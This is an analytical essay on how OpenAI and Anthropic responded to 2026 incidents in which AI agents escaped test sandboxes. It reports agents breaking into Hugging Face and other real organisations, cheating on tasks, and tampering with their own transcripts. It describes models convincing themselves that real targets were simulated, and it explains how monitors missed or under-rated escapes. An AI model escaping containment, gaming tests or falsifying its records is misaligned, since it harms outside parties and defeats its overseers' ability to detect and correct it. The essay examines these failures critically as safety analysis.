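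After the breach became public, he argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough as models became more capable. He argued that developers needed to fix the training that produced the behaviour, and he thought nobody knew how. He also cited results from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the breach, attempted to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent for a model from the rival company Anthropic. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026) he criticised OpenAI for leaving the test unsupervised after repeated warnings, but maintained that the most important failure was in alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

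Mowshowitz wrote this before the August report. OpenAI's plan meets part of his objection, because it aims to correct the models' behaviour as well as the sandbox. The company said it would reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It would also set thresholds for intervening in a training run when a model misbehaved.

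The disagreement is now mostly about whether such training works. OpenAI has published one encouraging comparison, which Mediafax reports. Some models had been writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors found such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the work summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent during the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. The rate fell eightfold, but the comparison covers only one kind of misbehaviour and relies on OpenAI's own count.

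### The August pauses

Rae and Alexander would give more weight to what OpenAI stopped doing than to what it wrote. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the breach. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run remained on hold. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, told reporters that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements.

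OpenAI also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that this added 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, responders were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June staff had let a test continue without having to show that it was safe. The new rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, whereas on the eve of the *Challenger* launch NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to delay.

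Not all of these decisions can be attributed to the breach. OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and its existing framework already called for safeguards during the development of such a model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach. The wider monitoring is better evidence that OpenAI revised its risk assumptions, because it covered models that had not reached the Critical level and some that OpenAI did not plan to release.

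### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the new restrictions. It was trying to work out who had written a blog post from a set of clues, and its searches had failed. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and sent the chatbot a series of questions.

The review of this event was very different from the response in June, partly because OpenAI had written down what it believed in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. One escape proved the first assumption false. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other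 training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

This passes the three-question test more clearly than anything OpenAI did before July. The assumption was explicit, a finding could contradict it, and an expensive decision changed within days although nobody outside the company had suffered serious harm. It was belief-changing learning from a near miss, by the definition used for the solvent depot.

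Monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's August rule had allowed 30 minutes.

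When OpenAI looked further, it found other occasions when agents had reached outside services by a similar route. According to Mediafax, the monitors underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some cases, they took an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out, although an agent can escape without finding anything useful. Dillon and Tinsley found the same error in their experiments, in which people judged a decision by its outcome.

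The September event also weakens the explanation that the July breach came from a rare combination of circumstances. A single agent kept trying to complete a task it could not finish and went outside its permitted environment, without encouragement from other agents on a message board. OpenAI pointed out that its training already penalised this behaviour, so further training might have reduced it, but the penalty had not yet prevented it. The consequences were far smaller than in July, which suggests that communication among agents made the July breach worse rather than causing agents to break out.

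### GPT-6.1 Astra and the GPT-4o update

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. Cancelling a finished product because of internal tests is another costly decision, and the company made it before any customer could be harmed.

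OpenAI had acted differently in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a review that May, the company said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, so it released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It had no specific test for flattery that might have backed up the testers' impressions.

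Afterwards OpenAI said that problems such as deception and unreliability would be grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence came from judgement rather than measurement. Its treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that policy, so the 2025 review may have influenced the decision as much as the breach did. But the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would now cancel a release because a few testers felt uneasy.

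The 2025 lesson was also limited to listening to testers before a launch, and OpenAI did not extend it to staff in general. The team that saw the message board in May 2026 was looking at training, where there was no launch to block. On both occasions, people inside OpenAI had noticed something wrong and the company carried on.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the writing of its safety reports for major launches, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He resigned shortly before publishing an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

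Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and strengthening safeguards in response. He thought that it made periodic failures inevitable and that the failures would grow as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slower planning, and to draw on the safety expertise of such fields. He also called for new science to show, before anyone built much more capable systems, that models would make safe choices when nobody was watching. He argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

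Robinson was asking whether learning from failures was still an acceptable way to develop more capable models. OpenAI's reviews had not asked this, and the company had been able to revise its beliefs about sandboxes, monitoring and attackers without doing so. It made each revision in order to continue developing such models more safely. In the terms of *Organizational learning II*, Robinson was asking OpenAI to reconsider the standards by which it judged its performance.

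Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. He added that it was strengthening the security of its research systems, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. His examples were real and count against the claim that OpenAI never puts safety ahead of a launch. They don't answer Robinson's argument about the method, because a company that pauses after every failure can still be relying on those failures to learn when it should slow down.

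Robinson's comparison also needs caution. The nuclear industry made many of its best-known reforms only after Three Mile Island, and Davis-Besse shows that redundancy and inspection do not always stop people from accepting a worsening fault. Robinson had direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work, but he had left in protest and acknowledged hiring a public relations firm.

### The replay test

On 29 October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the July agents' recorded activity through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

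OpenAI's reconstruction of the July incident is useful evidence that its monitors could catch a repetition, but much weaker evidence that they could catch unfamiliar behaviour, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after the incident specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account, notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

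The replay also tests only whether the alarm goes off. A 30-hour warning would have protected Hugging Face only if somebody had then stopped the agents. On 27 June a security tool worked and responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, but the test continued. In September the alarm went off within minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten that delay. 凤凰网 describes a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For frontier research, the output also stops if Control Room fails. This removes most of the technical delay, but a responder who thinks an alert is harmless would still not give the order.

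### The November account

OpenAI described its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them whenever they are used internally with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the research systems, so that staff can find gaps before a model in training does. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

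By then OpenAI had kept some of the main restrictions for about three months and tightened them after September. This is a better sign than a list of completed actions, since each restriction has drawbacks that managers could be tempted to reduce. But three months is short compared with the roughly two decades over which NASA came to treat falling foam as a maintenance matter. The new precautions partly resemble the several layers of protection and more deliberate planning that Robinson had asked for, but OpenAI decides for itself when they are sufficient.

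OpenAI has been slower to turn its practices into formal rules. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), at the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and it called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The latest confirmed version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and it is unclear whether its replacement has appeared. Until the replacement is published, outsiders cannot tell which of the new precautions OpenAI regards as permanent, or what result would oblige it to stop.

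OpenAI's decisions now depend heavily on tests of alignment. *How we measure alignment* (2026), which refers to safety documents for a newer model, GPT-6.2, describes the limits of these tests. Researchers can test a model in only a sample of the situations it might meet, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one study, OpenAI expected models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed to behave better in tests than in real use, but found that they respected warnings more often in real use. The result was reassuring about those models, but it also showed that the researchers had wrongly predicted how behaviour in their tests would differ from behaviour in real use.

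## Anthropic's changing account of its 2026 incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found signs of this on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems.

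Anthropic gave its first explanation on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three incidents came from exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

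Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained some of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems and gave the model access to a security company's systems. An unnamed research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The earliest incidents, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

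Like the Hugging Face breach, these incidents were accidents rather than near misses. They are still useful for studying how organisations revise beliefs, because Anthropic published its explanation at each stage and changed it twice in six weeks.

### A fault in the set-up

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and instructed them to attack. Such exercises often include realistic details, and Anthropic concluded that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It was cautiously optimistic, partly because the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own.

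The same report contained evidence against this explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, and had then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal, but still attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration.

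Anthropic said it took the approach of a blameless postmortem, which may have contributed to the error. Such a review depends on an honest account from the operator, and Anthropic accepted the reasoning that models write out while working as a true account of what they believed.

Perrow thought that investigators blame the operator because other findings cost more. In these incidents the operator was the model, which is also Anthropic's product. Finding a fault in the set-up would therefore cost the company less, since engineers can repair the set-up, whereas a fault in the model raises doubts about the product. The doctrine view would have predicted the July explanation, but it explains what Anthropic wrote afterwards less well.

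Within a week, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of one of the institute's own tests. The misconfiguration could not explain this case, because the institute had connected the test to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

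That is about one run in five. In the July search, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the institute tested a single model and counted a wider range of actions. The July figure was also a poor guide to how models behave once they are online, because it counted runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in many of those Claude may never have done so.

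### Two failures of alignment

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. One alignment failure was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both in documents about earlier models.

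Anthropic admitted that its security had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that each environment was sealed and each task solvable, because models often look for workarounds when a task is impossible.

Testers should also now write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". Once the old statement turned out to be false, a model could use it as a reason to think that the internet it had reached was simulated. The new wording is an instruction, so it applies whether or not the model has a connection.

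A few months earlier, in April, when the first of the three reported incidents took place, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort was expensive and, by Anthropic's account, did a lot of good. The company revised its beliefs about attacks on its own systems, but it did not examine the evaluations in which its models were practising attacks, especially those that outside firms ran.

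In the August post, Anthropic also said it suspected that the incidents were partly due to an underlying problem with flawed training tasks, which a model could complete only by cheating or could cheat on easily. It had known about such tasks for some time. In February it discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating, and in the spring it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems. Some flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

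To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several released models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

### Questions from Congress

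On 24 August, a week before the August post, Anthropic answered questions from members of Congress about the incidents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, quotes an Anthropic letter to Congress that called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." He says Anthropic later walked this back. Calvin did not date the letter, so it may or may not be the 24 August reply. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed the matter could have been handled better.

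Anthropic's later statements contradict only part of that sentence. In September the company called the models' actions misaligned, so the misconfiguration was no longer the main explanation. But it still maintained that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, and that it had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The phrase "misaligned goals" did not cover the most important possibility, that a model could do harm while pursuing exactly the goal it had been given.

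Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei on 2 September that the 24 August reply was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for and, by his account, had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked how often in the past year the company's internally used models had acted outside their authorised limits, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

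That last question matters most for judging what kind of failure this was. At OpenAI, people had seen warning signs and failed to pass them on. If nobody at Anthropic had seen any, the remedy would be better monitoring, but if somebody had, the company would also need to find out why the warning went no further. Casar observed that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair reading, since the search began only after another company's disclosure.

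Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, because outsiders could not check this without the logs. Anthropic later tested the claim and released a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. In its tests, Anthropic found that the filters on one released model would have blocked all three incidents, while those for a product that lets Claude act more independently would have blocked two. The transcript and test results are more useful than an assurance, though both still come from the company.

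### The September experiments

On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed. It wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

Anthropic based the withdrawal on experiments. It took the results that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1 per cent. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

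Researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made the model stop more often.

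The July explanation was partly right, however. When researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated one instead. Anthropic also warned that edited records can produce unrepresentative behaviour, and that it had relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. The experiments give good reason to doubt what the model wrote about its beliefs, but they do not establish what it believed.

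One of the main reasons for optimism in July was that the unnamed research model had decided to stop its attack. When researchers later reran the model from various points in its record, it continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic concluded that the decision to stop may have been luck. The company had given the model credit for a good outcome, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with the manager whose spacecraft happened to catch the sun.

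The written reasoning misled a monitor as well as the July investigators. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it took the reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. An investigator and a monitor that rely on the same account can both fail for the same reason. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

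Anthropic's most far-reaching admission was that its auditing before release had not alerted it to misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added one. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not reflect their behaviour on real systems.

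Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It saw examples during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward biased reasoning. The suspicion Anthropic voiced in August may still be right about recklessness, since a model's willingness to do harm for a high score and the way it interprets evidence may have different causes.

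### The incident that the first search missed

The September assessment also reported a fourth incident, which answered Casar's question about whether there had been only three. In August, Anthropic was gathering records to share with METR, the evaluation organisation that had also examined OpenAI's agents, when it found a set of runs that its July search had missed. One of them contained the fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, rather than the three months Anthropic had first reported.

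In July Anthropic had presented the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but its AI-assisted search had missed others. This error was arguably more serious than the single missed case, because it meant the company did not know everywhere the hazard could arise, however thoroughly it reviewed the runs it had found.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

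Finding all four known incidents is moderately good evidence that the search worked. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and one that caught 80 per cent would find them about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). So the search is unlikely to have been very poor, but it could still have missed an incident or two. The result is weaker evidence if the engineers designed the search with the four known cases in mind. It is also not evidence that the search would catch harm that leaves no sign of internet access.

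### A higher rating on similar evidence

On 14 August, while its explanation of the incidents was changing, Anthropic published a wider assessment of the dangers of its models. The *Risk Report* (2026), its second of the year, covered February to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the 186-page document, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

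Anthropic built its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It also listed ways the case could fail. Hidden capabilities might be stronger than it believed, models might recognise tests more often than it thought, and dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grew. A company that takes such doubts more seriously can raise its rating without contradicting itself, even if none of its claims has failed. Similarly, the managers of the second solvent depot had good reason to employ a night worker while still thinking the depot was probably safe.

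The drawback of choosing a rating this way is that outsiders learn more from it about the company's caution than about its evidence. If the same facts can support either rating, outsiders cannot tell what new fact would change it again.

The September findings are a good test of specific claims in the report. One is that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is unlikely, given Anthropic's alignment assessment. Less than four weeks later, the company acknowledged that its auditing had not warned it how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and Mythos 5 was one of the two models the argument mainly concerned. Anthropic regards the misalignment in the incidents as a more severe form of a known kind, so the claim about unknown misalignment could still be true. But the audits underestimated a known problem, which is a reason to trust them less to rule out unknown ones.

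### The correction to February's rating

Anthropic also corrected a risk rating it had published in February for known types of chemical and biological weapons, which it assesses separately from novel ones. According to ai.rud.is, it did so because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The risk had been higher than Anthropic had told the public, although the corrected rating was still no higher than "low".

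This was a clearer case of learning than the change to the misalignment rating, because Anthropic could name the fact that had changed its mind. February's rating had depended on a safeguard that was not fully working, much as the depot's managers had depended on a switch that would not trip. The correction was justified even if no one had used the gap, since the rating was supposed to describe the risk rather than the outcome. The other ratings also depend on safeguards that the company believes are working, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

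### Ratings and decisions

A revised rating counts as belief-changing learning only if a decision based on the old rating also changes. Anthropic changed several decisions in the summer of 2026, but it attributed those changes to the incidents rather than to the new rating. It had stopped its cybersecurity tests three weeks before it published the new misalignment rating. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed the cybersecurity tests and most of that training.

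Some restrictions have lasted longer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November the company said it had temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models internet access, and had introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still need it. This is good evidence that Anthropic no longer assumes a test environment is safe just because someone configured it to be safe.

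The higher rating itself is harder to connect to any decision. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, no longer committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under such a policy, raising the rating from "very low" to "low" does not necessarily require any action. Anthropic also continued to give selected partners access to Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of August, it was still preparing rules for these partners similar to those it had written for outside testers.

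A rise that stays near the bottom of the scale may not justify a major change of plan. But the rating would have been more useful to people outside Anthropic if the company had said in advance what a further rise would require it to do.

### What METR could check

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different access to each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. During Anthropic's checks, METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed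 that the risk was low.

Reviewers who have only a company's own report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but they cannot easily discover that a premise is false. Reviewers working only from the July incident report could have questioned how much Anthropic inferred from the models' written reasoning, but they could not have rerun the models or found the January incident. Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement with a low rating is therefore some evidence that the argument is sound, but little independent evidence that the facts it relies on are correct.

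METR had more material to draw on when it assessed the risk that AI would automate research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already rejected Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, because it did not think the February report adequately supported that conclusion.

METR examined the subject again in November, with access to extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold should prompt action while the risk is still low, so the disagreement could matter even though both organisations rated the risk as low. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for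 automated research since the February report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

### Candour and strategy

One could see all this as an organisation revising its beliefs in public. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of, ran experiments that could have contradicted its explanation, and withdrew the explanation when they did. The new account was worse for the company because it meant the models were at fault as well as their surroundings. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a good deal of alarming information when it did not have to.

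Another reading is that Anthropic changed its labels and procedures but not its strategy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with considerable effort on safety culture, but thought that many people there expected to muddle through by running things better than their competitors.

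That pace rests on the assumption that Anthropic makes AI safer by being among the leading developers. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that a company at the frontier is much better placed to raise standards across the industry. He cited costly decisions as proof that the company takes safety seriously, including a delay of several months before it released its most capable models to the general public. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. However, it began in February, long before the July search, so it does not show that Anthropic learned to do this from the incidents.

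Four break-ins during tests are weak evidence about whether Anthropic should be at the frontier at all. Its failed auditing is stronger evidence, because a developer that cannot reliably detect dangerous behaviour before release has less reason to think it can lead safely. Anthropic drew part of this conclusion in September, when it wrote that safety research needed to mature faster than the models' capabilities and supported a coordinated slowdown across the industry. It did not conclude that it should slow down alone, since, by Amodei's argument, a company that falls behind would lose the influence that the strategy is meant to provide.

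That argument would justify staying at the frontier after almost any incident, so these incidents could hardly have disproved it. Amodei could still be right. Anthropic's July explanation, however, could be tested, and the experiments showed that it was wrong.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check how the company applies the strategy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of development matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had made METR's work harder to check by redacting a lot of the report, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

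## Outside investigation and review practice at AI developers

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's researchers could not have established this from the public version alone, but they also reviewed the private version and other unpublished data.

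Outsiders with good access can find out that a developer's account is wrong. It is harder to tell whether outsiders make developers more likely to learn in ways that change their beliefs, because such learning also requires the developer to change a decision. Developers have mostly chosen what outsiders may examine and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerned the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report spending six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned only the first two days, at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had built the datasets and pointed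 out that the data were incomplete.

OpenAI set the period that METR's investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although it had agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

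They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers cannot correct for the effect without seeing the earlier drafts.

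*METR DFIR Role*, a blog post by the critic flyingpenguin, argues that the arrangement was a conflict of interest because OpenAI chose the dates, assembled the data, supplied the computing credits and could redact the result. It adds that for the first two visits the investigators had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample could show how agents attacked, but not how many had the chance to attack and didn't. The investigators' persistence improved the evidence, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts. This counts against the view that OpenAI controlled the outcome, though the investigators still needed OpenAI's agreement.

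### What the outsiders added

OpenAI said in July that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

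The agents' motive affects which remedy would work. Guarding the solutions more closely would do little to stop agents that already had them. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible addresses the reason they kept trying. OpenAI promised something like this in its August plan.

Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. It is therefore hard to blame the attack on a few faulty runs. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these 533 had already found a forbidden channel, so the percentage does not show what a typical agent would do.

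The investigators also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their dataset had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were partly false because an agent had made one command appear in the record while running another. All the cases they saw were minor, but the finding matters for every later review because investigators and monitors rely on these records to reconstruct what happened.

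### What they could not examine

Wijk and colleagues could not investigate most of the near misses that preceded the breach. The earlier incidents in training, including the May sighting of the first message board, were outside their remit, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The alert of 27 June fell within the period they covered, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and they discussed earlier events only briefly. They could therefore explain much about why the agents attacked, but not why warnings had failed to reach the people in charge or whether the remedies would be enough.

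The remit also did not include the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. During the takeover, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The investigators could not run the prototype behind most of the breach, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. This was a serious limitation, since rerunning a model led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of its own incidents. The investigators had to rely largely on what the prototype had written about its reasons. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

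OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, two days after the third visit. The investigators may have influenced that decision, but the timing is weak evidence that they did, because OpenAI already had its own findings and was separately concerned about the capabilities of its next model.

### METR's proposals for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before the first visit began, METR had set out what it thought such investigations needed. It wanted developers to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. It also wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents from the major developers in a report that May.

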